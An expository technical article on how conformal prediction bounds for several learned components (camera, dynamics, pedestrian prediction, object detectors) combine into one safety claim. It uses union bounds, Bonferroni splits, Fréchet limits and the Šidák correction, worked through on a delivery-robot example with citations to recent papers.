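# Union bounds and joint calibration when one safety claim rests on several learned components

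## A safety claim that rests on several error bounds

Many autonomous machines contain several learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. A delivery robot may use one neural network to work out its position from camera images, a second model to predict how its body will respond to a motor command, and a third to predict where a pedestrian will walk. All three make errors, so anyone who claims that the robot will not hit the pedestrian has to know how large those errors get and leave room for them.

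Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses recorded data to bound each component's error. Each bound has a miss rate, α, which is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The method assumes almost nothing about the component. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even if the model is bad and the distribution of the data is unknown.

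A safety claim that needs several bounds to hold at once can fail more often than any one of them. For example, a claim might depend on a camera bound, a motion model bound and a pedestrian bound, each of which holds on 95% of runs, where a run is one complete recorded execution of the system. Out of 100 runs, each bound fails on five. If no two of these failures occur on the same run, 15 runs contain a failure, and all three bounds hold on only 85. Reporting 95% for the whole claim because every component reached 95% would then understate the failure rate by a factor of three.

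### The two parts of the claim

A safety claim of this type has a deterministic part and a probabilistic part. The deterministic part is an implication: if every error stays within its bound, there is no collision. It comes from geometry or control theory, and no probability enters it. The probabilistic part is a number for the "if": the errors all stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α. Put together, they give

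$$P(\text{no collision}) \;\ge\; P(\text{all errors within bounds}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) use these two steps in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They first use conformal prediction to bound the error of a perception network over a whole trajectory. They then leave the camera out of the model, treat the network's error as a disturbance of limited size, and compute every state the system could reach if the disturbance took its worst allowed value at each step. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe whenever the bound holds.

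The same structure applies to other components and other kinds of bound. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies it to a learned dynamics model, where the uncertain quantity is the machine's own predicted state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the guidance of aircraft on taxiways as its case study. Conformal prediction produces a set of states the aircraft might be in, and a "shield" then permits an action only if it is permissible in every one of those states.

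The first inequality above does not hold in reverse. A robot whose error exceeds the bound may still miss the obstacle, because the deterministic part assumes the worst case. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) simulated a vehicle that steers between circular obstacles using noisy position measurements. From 500 runs at α = 0.05, they calibrated a bound of radius 0.0742 on the error of its state estimate, and in effect enlarged the obstacles to allow for that error. The vehicle stayed safe more often than the promised 95%, which they attributed to pessimism in the disturbance model and in their method of extending the error bound between sampling times.

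The deterministic part also relies on assumptions that α does not account for. Jahanshahi and Chen's proof needs a valid limit on how fast the estimation error can grow between two samples. If that limit is wrong, the implication fails, and α will not increase to reflect the failure, however much calibration data is used.

### A delivery robot crossing a yard

Consider a delivery robot that crosses a yard while a pedestrian walks through it. The crossing takes 20 time steps, and the robot's makers allow a total miss rate of 0.05 for the whole crossing. Three errors matter at each step:

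- e₁, the camera position error, in metres: how far the robot really stands from where its perception network places it.
- e₂, the velocity error of the dynamics model, in metres per second. It acts for one second before the controller corrects it, so an error of 0.1 m/s displaces the robot by 0.1 m.
- e₃, the pedestrian prediction error, in metres.

The planned clearance is the gap that the robot expects to leave between itself and the pedestrian, according to its own estimates. Each error can shrink that gap by at most its own effect, since by the triangle inequality no displacement brings two bodies closer by more than its length. The robot is therefore safe if, at every one of the 20 steps,

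$$\text{planned clearance} \;>\; e_1 + (1\,\text{s})\cdot e_2 + e_3 .$$

The robot cannot check this condition while it drives because its actual errors are unknown, so it has to use bounds q₁, q₂ and q₃ on them. Suppose these are 0.2 m, 0.1 m/s and 0.5 m. A planner that always keeps more than 0.8 m of clearance then guarantees the deterministic part of the safety claim, which is that no collision occurs if all three errors stay within their bounds for all 20 steps. Bounds that are larger than necessary make the robot keep more clearance than it needs, and if they are large enough, it can no longer cross the yard while anyone else is in it.

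In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to a simulated robot that must pass within 0.6 of two locations with probability 0.95, knowing them only through noisy sensors. They calibrate a bound C on the larger of the two sensor errors and make the planner pass within 0.6 − C of the *measured* locations. By the triangle inequality, the robot then passes within 0.6 of the true locations whenever the bound holds. They repeated the calibration 500 times each with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, and the bound held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the trials. These differences from 95% are about what chance alone would produce in 500 trials.

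### Split conformal prediction

Nearly all of this work uses split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method splits the data into one set that trains the component and another that calibrates its bound.

1. Train the perception network, and then leave it alone.
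2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how wrong the component was on a run, larger meaning worse. Here the score is the largest of the 20 position errors in the run.
3. Record n further runs that played no part in the training, with some more accurate instrument supplying the robot's true position, and compute the score of each.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at place k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the bound q₁.

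With 500 runs and α = 0.05, (n+1)(1−α) is 475.95, so the bound is the 476th smallest score. The 475th would be enough to cover 95% of the recorded runs, but the bound must apply to a run outside the 500, which requires going one place higher. With very few runs, the formula gives a place beyond the end of the list, and the only valid bound is infinity. Lindemann and colleagues give the minimum as n ≥ (1−α)/α, which is 19 runs at α = 0.05, with the largest of the 19 scores as the bound.

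The proof that the bound covers a new run uses only ranks. It assumes that the n calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If we also assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, every ordering of the n+1 scores is equally likely, so the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1).

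Now compare the new score with the k-th smallest *calibration* score. If the new score does not exceed it, at most k−1 old scores lie below the new one, so the new one is among the k smallest of the whole collection. If it does exceed it, at least k old scores lie below, and it is not. The two events are the same event, and so

$$P(\text{new score} \le q_1) \;=\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;=\; \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

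For the 500 runs, this probability is 476/501, or 95.01%. Ties between scores can only raise it. Without ties, it cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so a single conformal bound exceeds its target coverage by at most a fifth of a percentage point here. Any excess coverage when several bounds must hold together must therefore come from how they are combined.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the network. A poor network has large scores and gets a large bound, which is still valid but may be so large that the robot cannot move. The argument does require that the score be chosen without using the calibration runs. If an engineer tries ten definitions of the score on the 500 runs and keeps the one with the smallest bound, the recorded runs have influenced the rule and the new run has not, so the new run is no longer an ordinary member of the collection. Formally, Angelopoulos, Barber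 and Bates require the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable given the training data.

### Why the run is the unit

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Runs that are independent and come from one distribution are exchangeable. Runs drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because each draw affects what remains for the next.

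The 20 steps inside a run do not meet even this weaker condition, because their order matters. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that errors in predicting a pedestrian's position usually grow as the prediction extends further ahead, so swapping step 2 with step 20 changes the joint distribution. Errors at neighbouring steps also tend to be similar, because glare that affects the camera at step 7 is probably still there at step 8. The 500 calibration runs therefore provide only 500 data points for this purpose, although they contain 10,000 position errors.

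Scoring whole runs removes the problem. A run's score is one number computed from everything that happened in the run, so if the runs are exchangeable, their scores are too, no matter how the errors within each run depend on one another. Jahanshahi and Chen note that they need no independence within a run because the complete error trajectory counts as one sample.

The new run has to belong with the calibration runs too. That means the same yard, the same sort of pedestrians and the same controller. The last condition hides a small circle, because the bound goes into the planner, the planner changes how the robot drives, and different driving may produce different errors. Jahanshahi and Chen deal with it by recording their runs under the very controller that they will deploy and repeating the calibration until the radius settles. (In their own case study the control input happens to cancel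 out of the estimation error, so repetition changed nothing. A robot that drives more slowly when its bound is larger, and so gets sharper images, would not be so lucky.)

### What the guarantee averages over

The probability in a conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over both the new run and the draw of the calibration runs. If many teams each recorded their own 500 runs, computed their own bound and sent their robot across the yard once, the camera error would stay within the team's bound in at least 95% of those crossings, on average. Lindemann and colleagues say that the guarantee for a robot controller likewise holds on average over the calibration and test runs, not for an individual run.

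A team has only one calibration set, so its bound will cover somewhat more or less than 95% of future runs. If the scores are continuous, the true coverage follows a beta distribution. With 500 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, so the true coverage will usually lie between 93% and 97%. With 100 runs, the standard deviation is about two percentage points.

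A team that wants to reduce this risk can use a higher score in the sorted list as its bound. Lindemann and colleagues give two formulas for choosing a bound that, with probability 1 − β over the draw of the calibration runs, covers at least 1 − α of future runs. For 500 calibration runs, α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the simpler formula moves the bound from the 476th score to the largest, and the formula suited to small miss rates moves it to the 492nd.

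Because the guarantee is an average over new runs, the failures it allows can be concentrated in one kind of run. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and a method that is always right about A and never about B. The method still meets a 90% coverage guarantee. In the yard, if one crossing in twenty takes place in heavy rain, a valid 95% bound on the camera error may fail on every rainy crossing. Such clustering is plausible. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, note that perception errors depend on the state of the machine, since images may blur at high speed and laser range-finders may suffer from reflections at particular orientations.

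### Coverage of each component and joint coverage

Suppose the robot's makers now calibrate all three components as above, each at a miss rate of 0.05. Write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the largest camera, velocity and pedestrian errors in a run. What they have is coverage of each component:

$$P(E_1\le q_1)\ge 0.95,\qquad P(E_2\le q_2)\ge 0.95,\qquad P(E_3\le q_3)\ge 0.95 .$$

The deterministic argument starts from "if *every* error stays within its bound", so what the claim needs is joint coverage, the probability that all the bounds hold on the same run:

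$$P(E_1\le q_1 \ \text{and}\ E_2\le q_2 \ \text{and}\ E_3\le q_3)\;\ge\; 0.95 .$$

The first line does not imply the second. It guarantees only the 85% of the opening example.

The same gap arises between time steps when each step is calibrated separately, and it is wider there. Cleaveland and colleagues distinguish a bound that holds with a given probability *for each* step from bounds that hold with that probability *over all* steps. If twenty bounds each fail on 5% of runs, the failures could, in the worst case, all fall on different runs, leaving no run on which every bound holds. Similarly, the aircraft shield's conformal sets contain the true state with a chosen probability for each observation, so its developers claim only "local safety".

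Testing the components separately cannot determine how often all their bounds hold together, however many runs go into each test. If one team certifies the camera on one set of recordings and another certifies the pedestrian predictor on a different set, neither set shows whether the two fail on the same crossings. If three bounds each hold on exactly 95% of runs, their joint coverage may be anywhere between 85% and 95%. To promise 95% for the crossing, the makers must either use the union bound and lower the three miss rates until they sum to 0.05, or record all three errors on the same runs and calibrate a single score for the whole run, such as the largest scaled error.

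## Dividing the miss rate with a union bound

The union bound is an inequality about several things that can go wrong: the probability that at least one of them happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For the delivery robot, let F₁ be the event that the camera error exceeds its bound at some step of a run, and let F₂ and F₃ be the same events for the velocity error and the pedestrian prediction error. With m such events in general,

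$$P(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_m)\;\le\; P(F_1)+P(F_2)+\dots+P(F_m).$$

To prove the inequality, let N be the number of bounds that fail on a run, and let A be 1 if at least one fails and 0 otherwise. A is never larger than N, so the average of A is at most the average of N. The average of A is the left side of the inequality. The average of N is the right side, because N is a sum of m counts, each either 0 or 1, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

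The two sides are equal when no run has more than one failure, as in the opening example of three 95% bounds. When two failures occur in the same run, the sum counts that run twice and overstates the risk by an amount that depends on how the failures cluster.

The inequality is named after George Boole, the nineteenth-century logician. Carlo Emilio Bonferroni published a wider family of such inequalities in 1936, and in 1961 Olive Jean Dunn showed how to use the simplest of them to make several confidence intervals hold simultaneously.

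### The Bonferroni split

A Bonferroni split uses the inequality backwards. The robot's makers start from the total miss rate α that they can accept and divide it into shares α₁, …, α_m that sum to α. They then calibrate each component by ordinary split conformal prediction, using its own share as the miss rate. Each bound q_k then satisfies P(E_k > q_k) ≤ α_k, where E_k is the component's largest error in a run, and therefore

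$$P(E_k\le q_k \text{ for every } k)\;\ge\;1-\sum_{k=1}^{m} P(E_k>q_k)\;\ge\;1-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\;=\;1-\alpha .$$

With three components and α = 0.05, an equal split gives each component a miss rate of 1/60, or about 1.67%. With 500 calibration runs, each bound moves up from the 476th smallest score to the 493rd, so the robot has to keep more clearance.

The m bounds can belong to different components, time steps, or regions of the state space. Geng and colleagues, for example, calibrate separate perception bounds for different regions.

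### What the proof needs

The guarantee holds however the errors are correlated, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. For example, it still holds when fog blurs the camera image and spoils the pedestrian prediction on the same run.

The union bound also holds when the components' calibration data are related. If the makers calibrate all three components on the same 500 runs, an unusually easy set of recordings will make all three bounds too small together. The proof still holds because each P(F_k) averages over the draw of the calibration runs as well as over the new run. The calibration sets can also overlap partly or not at all, so three companies can each calibrate their own component, keep their recordings private, and share only a bound and a miss rate.

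The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, applies the union bound to many related failures. It estimates how often a classifier outputs class i when the true class is j, for every pair of d classes, and puts an interval around each of the d² estimates. It adds d more intervals for how often the classifier outputs each class on new data, which makes 110 intervals for ten classes. The d² estimates are not independent, because they all come from one labelled sample. If each interval fails with probability at most δ, the union bound still gives a probability of at least 1 − (d + d²)δ that they all hold.

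The same addition applies to the stricter guarantee in which a bound reaches its coverage with probability 1 − β over the draw of the calibration runs. Suppose bound k covers at least 1 − α_k of future runs with confidence 1 − β_k. Then, with confidence at least 1 − Σβ_k, all the bounds hold together on at least 1 − Σα_k of future runs. A team that wants 90% confidence in the final claim therefore has to calibrate each of its three components at about 96.7% confidence, if it splits the remaining 10% equally.

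The proof requires every separate bound to be true. Suppose the pedestrian team recorded its runs at a quiet site, and in the yard its bound fails on 10% of crossings instead of 1.67%. The union bound still holds for the real failure rates, but these now sum to 13.3%, so the makers can claim only 86.7% joint coverage. All three bounds must also apply to the same population of new runs. A bound that was true when a team tested its component alone may no longer be true once the component runs inside the whole system.

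The union bound must also include every failure that can break the deterministic argument for no collision. If the robot can fail to detect the pedestrian, that failure needs its own share of the miss rate, because a bound on the prediction error doesn't cover it.

### The smallest usable sample

Smaller shares need more data, because the place ⌈(n+1)(1−α_k)⌉ must still lie within the list of n scores. Since n is a whole number, the rounding makes no difference to this condition:

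$$(n+1)(1-\alpha_k)\le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha_k\ge\frac{1}{n+1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha_k}-1 .$$

With equal shares, α_k = α/m, and the condition becomes

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{m}{\alpha}-1 .$$

At α = 0.05, one bound needs 19 runs, three need 59, and every further bound adds 20. Giving each of the three components a separate bound at each of the 20 time steps would require 60 bounds and 1,199 runs. With fewer runs, the bounds would be infinite and the robot could not move. The makers' 500 runs are enough for at most 25 bounds with equal shares of the miss rate.

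These minimums apply to each component. If the makers measure all three errors on the same runs, 59 runs in total are enough, but three teams with separate recordings need 59 each.

A sample of the minimum size gives a poor bound. With 59 runs and a share of 1/60, the bound is the largest recorded error, so a single unusual run can set it. If the scores are continuous, the true miss rate has a mean of 1.67% and a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the mean. With 500 runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6 points.

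### Unequal shares

The shares only have to sum to α, so the makers can give larger shares of the miss rate to the components where this reduces the clearance most.

For a sample of fixed size, the shares are easiest to treat as whole places in the sorted lists. If a component's bound is the j-th largest of its 500 scores, and no two scores are equal, its miss probability is j/501. With a total of 0.05, the makers can distribute 25 places, since 25/501 is just under 5%. Equal shares give each component eight places and leave one over.

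How best to distribute the places depends on how quickly each bound grows as its miss rate falls. Suppose earlier test drives suggest that halving the miss rate adds 0.02 m to the camera bound, 0.01 m/s to the velocity bound and 0.10 m to the pedestrian bound. The last is large because pedestrians occasionally turn round or start to run. Each bound then has the form

$$q_k(\alpha_k)=c_k+s_k\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha_k},$$

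where s_k is the amount that a halving adds. The velocity error acts for one second, so an increase of 0.01 m/s costs 0.01 m of clearance, and the required clearance is simply the sum of the three bounds. At the best split, moving a sliver of miss rate from one component to another must no longer reduce this sum. That requires s_k/α_k to be the same for all components, which means

$$\alpha_k=\alpha\,\frac{s_k}{s_1+s_2+s_3}.$$

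The s_k are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 10, so the best shares are about 0.0077, 0.0038 and 0.0385. The nearest whole places are 4, 2 and 19, which give shares of 0.008, 0.004 and 0.038. The table uses the robot's earlier bounds of 0.2 m, 0.1 m/s and 0.5 m as the equal-share bounds.

| Component | Equal share | Bound | Unequal share | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1/60 (8th largest score) | 0.20 m | 0.008 (4th largest) | 0.22 m |
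| Dynamics | 1/60 (8th largest score) | 0.10 m/s | 0.004 (2nd largest) | 0.12 m/s |
| Pedestrian | 1/60 (8th largest score) | 0.50 m | 0.038 (19th largest) | 0.38 m |
| Required clearance | | 0.80 m | | 0.72 m |

Both splits guarantee 95% joint coverage, but the unequal one requires 8 cm less clearance. The camera and velocity bounds each require 2 cm more, and the pedestrian bound requires 12 cm less. The best shares depend on the deterministic argument as well as on the errors. If the velocity error acted for five seconds before the controller corrected it, halving its miss rate would add 0.05 m to the required clearance, and the best shares would be in the ratio 2 : 5 : 10.

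A small share also raises the minimum sample. The dynamics model's share of 0.004 needs at least 249 runs, whereas equal shares needed 59.

### Why the final bounds need fresh runs

The makers must not use the scores that will set the bounds to choose the shares, for the same reason that an engineer must not use them to define the score. One split may have the least clearance on the calibration runs partly by chance, and that part of its advantage will not carry over to a new run.

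In a constructed example, two teams each calibrate one component on 59 separate runs, and the total miss rate is 0.05, or 3/60. One component's bound is the largest of its 59 scores, which gives a miss rate of 1/60. The other component's bound is the second largest of its scores, which gives 2/60. These rates hold, and sum to 5%, if the teams decide in advance which component gets the higher rate.

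Now suppose the makers look at both lists first. To get the smallest total clearance, they give the extra place to the component with the wider gap between its largest and second-largest scores. But a new error is more likely to fall in a wider gap. If both errors have the same uniform distribution, a gap chosen in advance contains a new error with probability 1/60, or 1.67%. The wider of two independent gaps contains one with probability 2/60 − 1/119, or 2.49%. The expected miss rates now sum to 5.83%, though the makers still believe the total is 5%. If the two components never fail on the same run, the safety claim will fail 5.83% of the time.

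The makers can avoid this problem by using separate data, for example 200 pilot runs to choose the shares and 500 fresh runs to compute the bounds. The shares then don't depend on the fresh runs, so the proof applies again. A bad choice of shares makes the bounds larger than necessary, but they are still valid.

The University of Pennsylvania lecture follows this procedure for a question-answering system with two learned parts. A retriever finds passages that may contain the answer, and a language model reads them. When asked when the Chicago Cubs last won the World Series before 2016, the system relies on a passage about 1945 and wrongly answers "1945". With conformal prediction, the retriever returns a set of passages, the language model returns a set of answers for each passage, and the combined set includes the right year, 1908. The total miss rate is the sum of a share for retrieval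 and a share for the language model. Bayesian optimisation searches for the two shares that give the smallest answer sets on an optimisation set kept separate from the calibration data.

The lecture also describes a calibration method whose guarantee covers every miss rate at once. In principle, the makers could then look at the scores before choosing the shares, but the method adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the estimated miss rate, where δ is the probability that the whole calibration fails. With n = 500 runs and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, which is more than the robot's entire miss rate. Recording fresh runs is much more practical at this scale.

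### Adding miss rates through a program

Ramalingam, Park and Bastani's *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the union bound to whole neurosymbolic programs, which mix learned components with ordinary code. Its main example is a program that runs an object detector on a photograph and counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge. If the detector misses one of them, the count is wrong even though the counting code is correct.

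Their method replaces each learned component's single output with a conformal prediction set, which contains the true output with a stated probability. For the detector, this means an interval for each coordinate of an object, a set of possible categories, and a mark that shows whether the object is definitely or only possibly there. The rest of the program then runs on sets instead of single values, using abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis in which every operation takes sets as inputs and returns a set that contains every result those inputs could produce. For example, adding a number between 1 and 3 to a number between 2 and 4 gives a number between 3 and 7. If all the input sets contain the true values, the output set contains the true result. Like the geometric argument for the robot, this step is deterministic and holds whenever all the bounds do.

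In the photograph, two people stand near the left edge, but the unmodified program counts one. Propagating the detector's sets gives a count between 1 and 3. Ramalingam and colleagues also calibrate the final count directly, by comparing the unmodified program's count with the correct one on the calibration images. Here, this gives a count between 0 and 2. If neither calibration fails, both ranges contain the true count, so the program can report their overlap, 1 to 2.

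The second calibration has to be paid for. For an operation with k inputs, the miss rates must satisfy

$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\epsilon_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\epsilon_i ,$$

where ε is the total, ε₀ is the share for calibrating the result directly, and the other ε_i are the shares of the inputs. This is a plain union bound. Ramalingam and colleagues allow equal shares of ε/(1+k), but they advise larger shares for the predictors that are less conservative, and say that it is typically enough to tune the balance between ε₀ and the rest. A single calibration set serves all the learned components, which the union bound permits.

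Loops are harder because nobody knows beforehand how often the program will call a component. In the worked example, the first pass through the loop gets a share of ε/2 and the second a share of ε/4. If the halving continues, the shares never sum to more than ε, however long the loop runs. But later passes need many more calibration examples. With ε = 0.05, the tenth pass has a share of 0.05/1,024 and needs at least 20,479. Fewer examples are also available for later passes, since an example can calibrate a given pass only if its own execution gets that far. A robot that called its camera network in such a loop would soon have too few examples, and its bounds would become infinite.

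Ramalingam and colleagues tested the method on programs that process handwritten digits from MNIST and everyday photographs from MS-COCO, and report that it met the coverage guarantee with prediction sets of reasonable size. *Quasar* (2025) presents a programming language for code written by language models and adopts the same scheme for calls to other learned models. It reports meeting a 10% error target across 100 random splits.

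### Finding the label and then the box

An object detector predicts what an object is and where the edges of the box around it lie. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) calibrate the box errors separately for each class, since the errors for buses are little help in predicting those for bicycles. Choosing the right bound for an object in a new image therefore requires its class, which the detector may have predicted incorrectly.

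They therefore calibrate the label first, at a miss rate α_L, to get a set of labels that probably contains the true one. They also calibrate the boxes, at a miss rate α_B, and then use the largest bound of any class in the set for each edge of the box. The box is safe if the label set contains the true class and the box errors stay within that class's bounds.

Unlike Ramalingam and colleagues, they multiply the two coverage rates and claim a joint coverage of at least (1 − α_L)(1 − α_B). They argue that the guarantees are conditionally independent because the two procedures run in sequence. But running them in sequence does not make their errors independent, since a car half hidden behind a lorry may be hard both to classify and to locate. The union bound needs no assumption about dependence and gives almost the same coverage. With their settings of α_L = 0.01 and α_B = 0.1, it guarantees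 89%, compared with the 89.1% they would get by multiplying. With 0.05 for each step, the alternative they mention, the figures are 90% and 90.25%.

Their experiments also show that giving the label a small share of the miss rate can make the boxes tighter. A system that always includes every class in the set needs no share for the label, but each edge then gets the largest bound of any class, and the boxes become much too wide. With a share of 0.01 for the label, the sets contained four labels or fewer on average and the boxes were reasonably tight. Using only the detector's top label also gave small boxes, but it consistently missed the label target. Across the three image collections they tested, only the calibrated label sets and the full list of classes consistently met the targets for both label and box.

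A label share of 0.01 separately requires at least 99 calibration objects of *each class*. The COCO validation images contain 283 buses, and Timans and colleagues use half of the images for calibration, so the bus class exceeds the minimum by only about 40 objects.

A box has four edges, so the box step makes a joint claim about all four. Timans and colleagues prove the union bound for this step and give α_B/4 as the Bonferroni share of each edge, but their main results use a correction that exploits the correlation between the edges and produces narrower boxes. The guarantee applies only to objects the detector finds. A driving system that relied on these boxes to avoid collisions would need a further share of the miss rate for objects the detector overlooks.

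## How dependence decides what the union bound wastes

Engineers often call the union bound conservative, meaning that the real miss rate is lower than the promised one. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) call a Bonferroni split among the four coordinates of a box conservative in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, though they adopt it for its simplicity. Whether this is true depends on how often the bounds fail on the same run.

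### The Fréchet limits

Suppose m bounds have miss rates p₁, …, p_m. The probability that at least one of them fails must then lie between two limits:

$$\max_k p_k\;\le\;P(\text{at least one failure})\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}p_k\Big).$$

These are the Fréchet limits, which Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935. The upper limit is the union bound, capped at 1. The lower limit holds because at least one bound fails on every run where the least reliable bound fails.

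The joint miss rate equals the lower limit if the other bounds fail only on runs where the least reliable one also fails, and the upper limit if no two bounds fail on the same run. The table shows 10,000 runs of a robot whose camera bound and pedestrian bound each fail on exactly 5% of them.

| Failure pattern | Both fail | Only camera fails | Only pedestrian bound fails | Neither fails | Joint miss rate |
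|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same runs | 500 | 0 | 0 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Independent | 25 | 475 | 475 | 9,025 | 9.75% |
| Disjoint runs | 0 | 500 | 500 | 9,000 | 10% |

For two bounds, the exact relation is

$$P(F_1\text{ or }F_2)=p_1+p_2-P(F_1\text{ and }F_2),$$

so the union bound overstates the risk by the rate of double failures and by nothing else.

### The true miss rate at a nominal 5%

Suppose the makers use a Bonferroni split to divide 0.05 equally among m bounds, and each bound fails exactly as often as its share allows. If the failures are independent, the joint miss rate is 1 − (1 − 0.05/m)^m. If all the bounds always fail together, it is 0.05/m.

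| Number of bounds | Share of each | Disjoint failures | Independent failures | Failures always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/60 | 0.0500 | 0.0492 | 0.0167 |
| 60 | 1/1,200 | 0.0500 | 0.0488 | 0.0008 |

When errors are independent, the union bound therefore wastes almost nothing. Two independent failures with a probability of 1/60 each coincide on only one run in 3,600, so the bound rarely counts a run twice. As the 5% total is split among more bounds, the chance of at least one failure falls towards 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 0.0488. The delivery robot loses more from rounding to whole places in the sorted list. With 500 runs, its three equal shares of 8/501 sum to 4.79%, a loss of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.08 from independence.

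The union bound is wasteful only when failures cluster much more than chance would produce. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2025) shows with real data how much this varies. The researchers trained a model to predict several quantities and calibrated a separate conformal interval for each, at a miss rate of 10%. The joint miss rates below are without any correction for the number of intervals. The limits and the figures for independent misses come from the formulas above.

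| Data | Number of intervals | Fréchet limits | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website traffic | 3 | 10% to 30% | 27% | 17% |
| River flow | 8 | 10% to 80% | 57% | 50% |
| Product prices | 16 | 10% to 100% | 81% | 50% |

The river errors behave almost as if they were independent, while the price errors cluster strongly. When Timans and colleagues used a Bonferroni split with a total allowed miss rate of 10%, the joint miss rate was 8% for the rivers and 4% for the prices. In their separate simulation with normally distributed errors, the joint miss rate under the split fell towards zero as the correlation rose, and fell faster with more bounds.

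The Bonferroni correction relies only on the union bound, which holds under any dependence. Timans and colleagues derive it this way, but they also describe it as presuming independence. It is easy to think the correction requires independence, because it is nearly exact when misses are independent and miss rates are small.

### How much larger the bounds become

A joint miss rate of 0.0008 is about 60 times lower than the acceptable 0.05. The robot therefore keeps more clearance than it needs, and how much more depends on how fast the bound grows as its miss rate shrinks.

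Take 60 errors that all have the same distribution and always exceed a given radius together. A radius that one error exceeds with probability 0.05 would be enough for all 60. The union bound instead requires a radius that each error exceeds with probability only 0.05/60, or 1/1,200. Three standard distributions give very different ratios between these radii:

- For a normal error with standard deviation σ, bounded on both sides, the needed radius is 1.96σ and the union bound's is 3.34σ. The ratio is 1.7.
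- For an error with an exponential tail, P(E > r) = e^(−r/s), so r = s·ln(1/p), where p is the miss rate. The radii are s·ln 20 = 3.00s and s·ln 1,200 = 7.09s, with a ratio of 2.4.
- For a Pareto tail of index 2, P(E > r) = (r₀/r)², so r = r₀/√p. The radii are 4.47r₀ and 34.6r₀. Their ratio is √60, or 7.7.

In the exponential case, each halving of the miss rate adds a fixed length to the radius. In the Pareto case, each halving multiplies the radius by √2, so it adds more than the last. With three bounds instead of 60, the ratios are only 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7. Prediction errors in a yard also cannot follow a Pareto tail indefinitely, because a pedestrian can walk only so far in the time the prediction covers. The factor of 7.7 is better read as a warning about occasional very large errors than as a forecast for this robot.

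The robot's bounds follow the exponential pattern, so each halving of all three miss rates adds 0.13 m to the required clearance. If the three components always failed together, each could have a miss rate of the whole 5% instead of a third of it. That is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 fewer halvings, which would reduce the required clearance from 0.80 m to 0.59 m. If their failures were independent, the clearance could be reduced by about 3 mm.

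The same distinction appears in the data from Timans and colleagues. Their correction, which accounts for how the errors rank together, reached joint coverage of 90% or 91% on all three datasets. The Bonferroni intervals were 18% wider than theirs for river flow, 41% wider for product prices and 45% wider for website traffic.

### The Šidák correction

The Šidák correction, named after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák, gives each bound the largest equal share that independent failures would allow. If each of m bounds holds with probability 1 − a and the failures are independent, all of them hold with probability (1 − a)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives

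$$a = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}.$$

For three bounds and α = 0.05, the Šidák share is 1.695%, compared with 1.667% under a Bonferroni split. With 500 calibration runs, both shares select the eighth largest score, so the robot's bounds don't change. For 60 bounds, the Šidák share reduces the radius by about 0.2% for normal errors, 0.4% for exponential tails and 1.3% for the Pareto tail.

Timans and colleagues also tested this correction. Its intervals had exactly the same average widths as Bonferroni's for website traffic and product prices, and were about 3% narrower for river flow. Rounding would explain this pattern. If a fifth of each dataset was used for calibration, both corrections set the bound for prices at the 12th largest of about 1,960 scores, while for river flow the Šidák share moves the bound from the 22nd largest score to the 23rd.

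In return for this small gain, the correction needs an assumption. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, point out that real scores may not be independent, and that some kinds of dependence would push the joint miss rate above its target. Full independence is more than the correction requires. It is enough that the bounds hold together at least as often as independent bounds would:

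$$P(\text{all bounds hold})\;\ge\;\prod_{k=1}^{m}P(\text{bound }k\text{ holds}).$$

Positive dependence of this kind is plausible when the same conditions make every component worse. Šidák proved in 1967 that the inequality holds for jointly normal errors centred on zero, whatever their correlations, as long as each bound limits the absolute size of its error. Conformal prediction does not assume that errors are jointly normal, so a team using it would have to justify the inequality separately.

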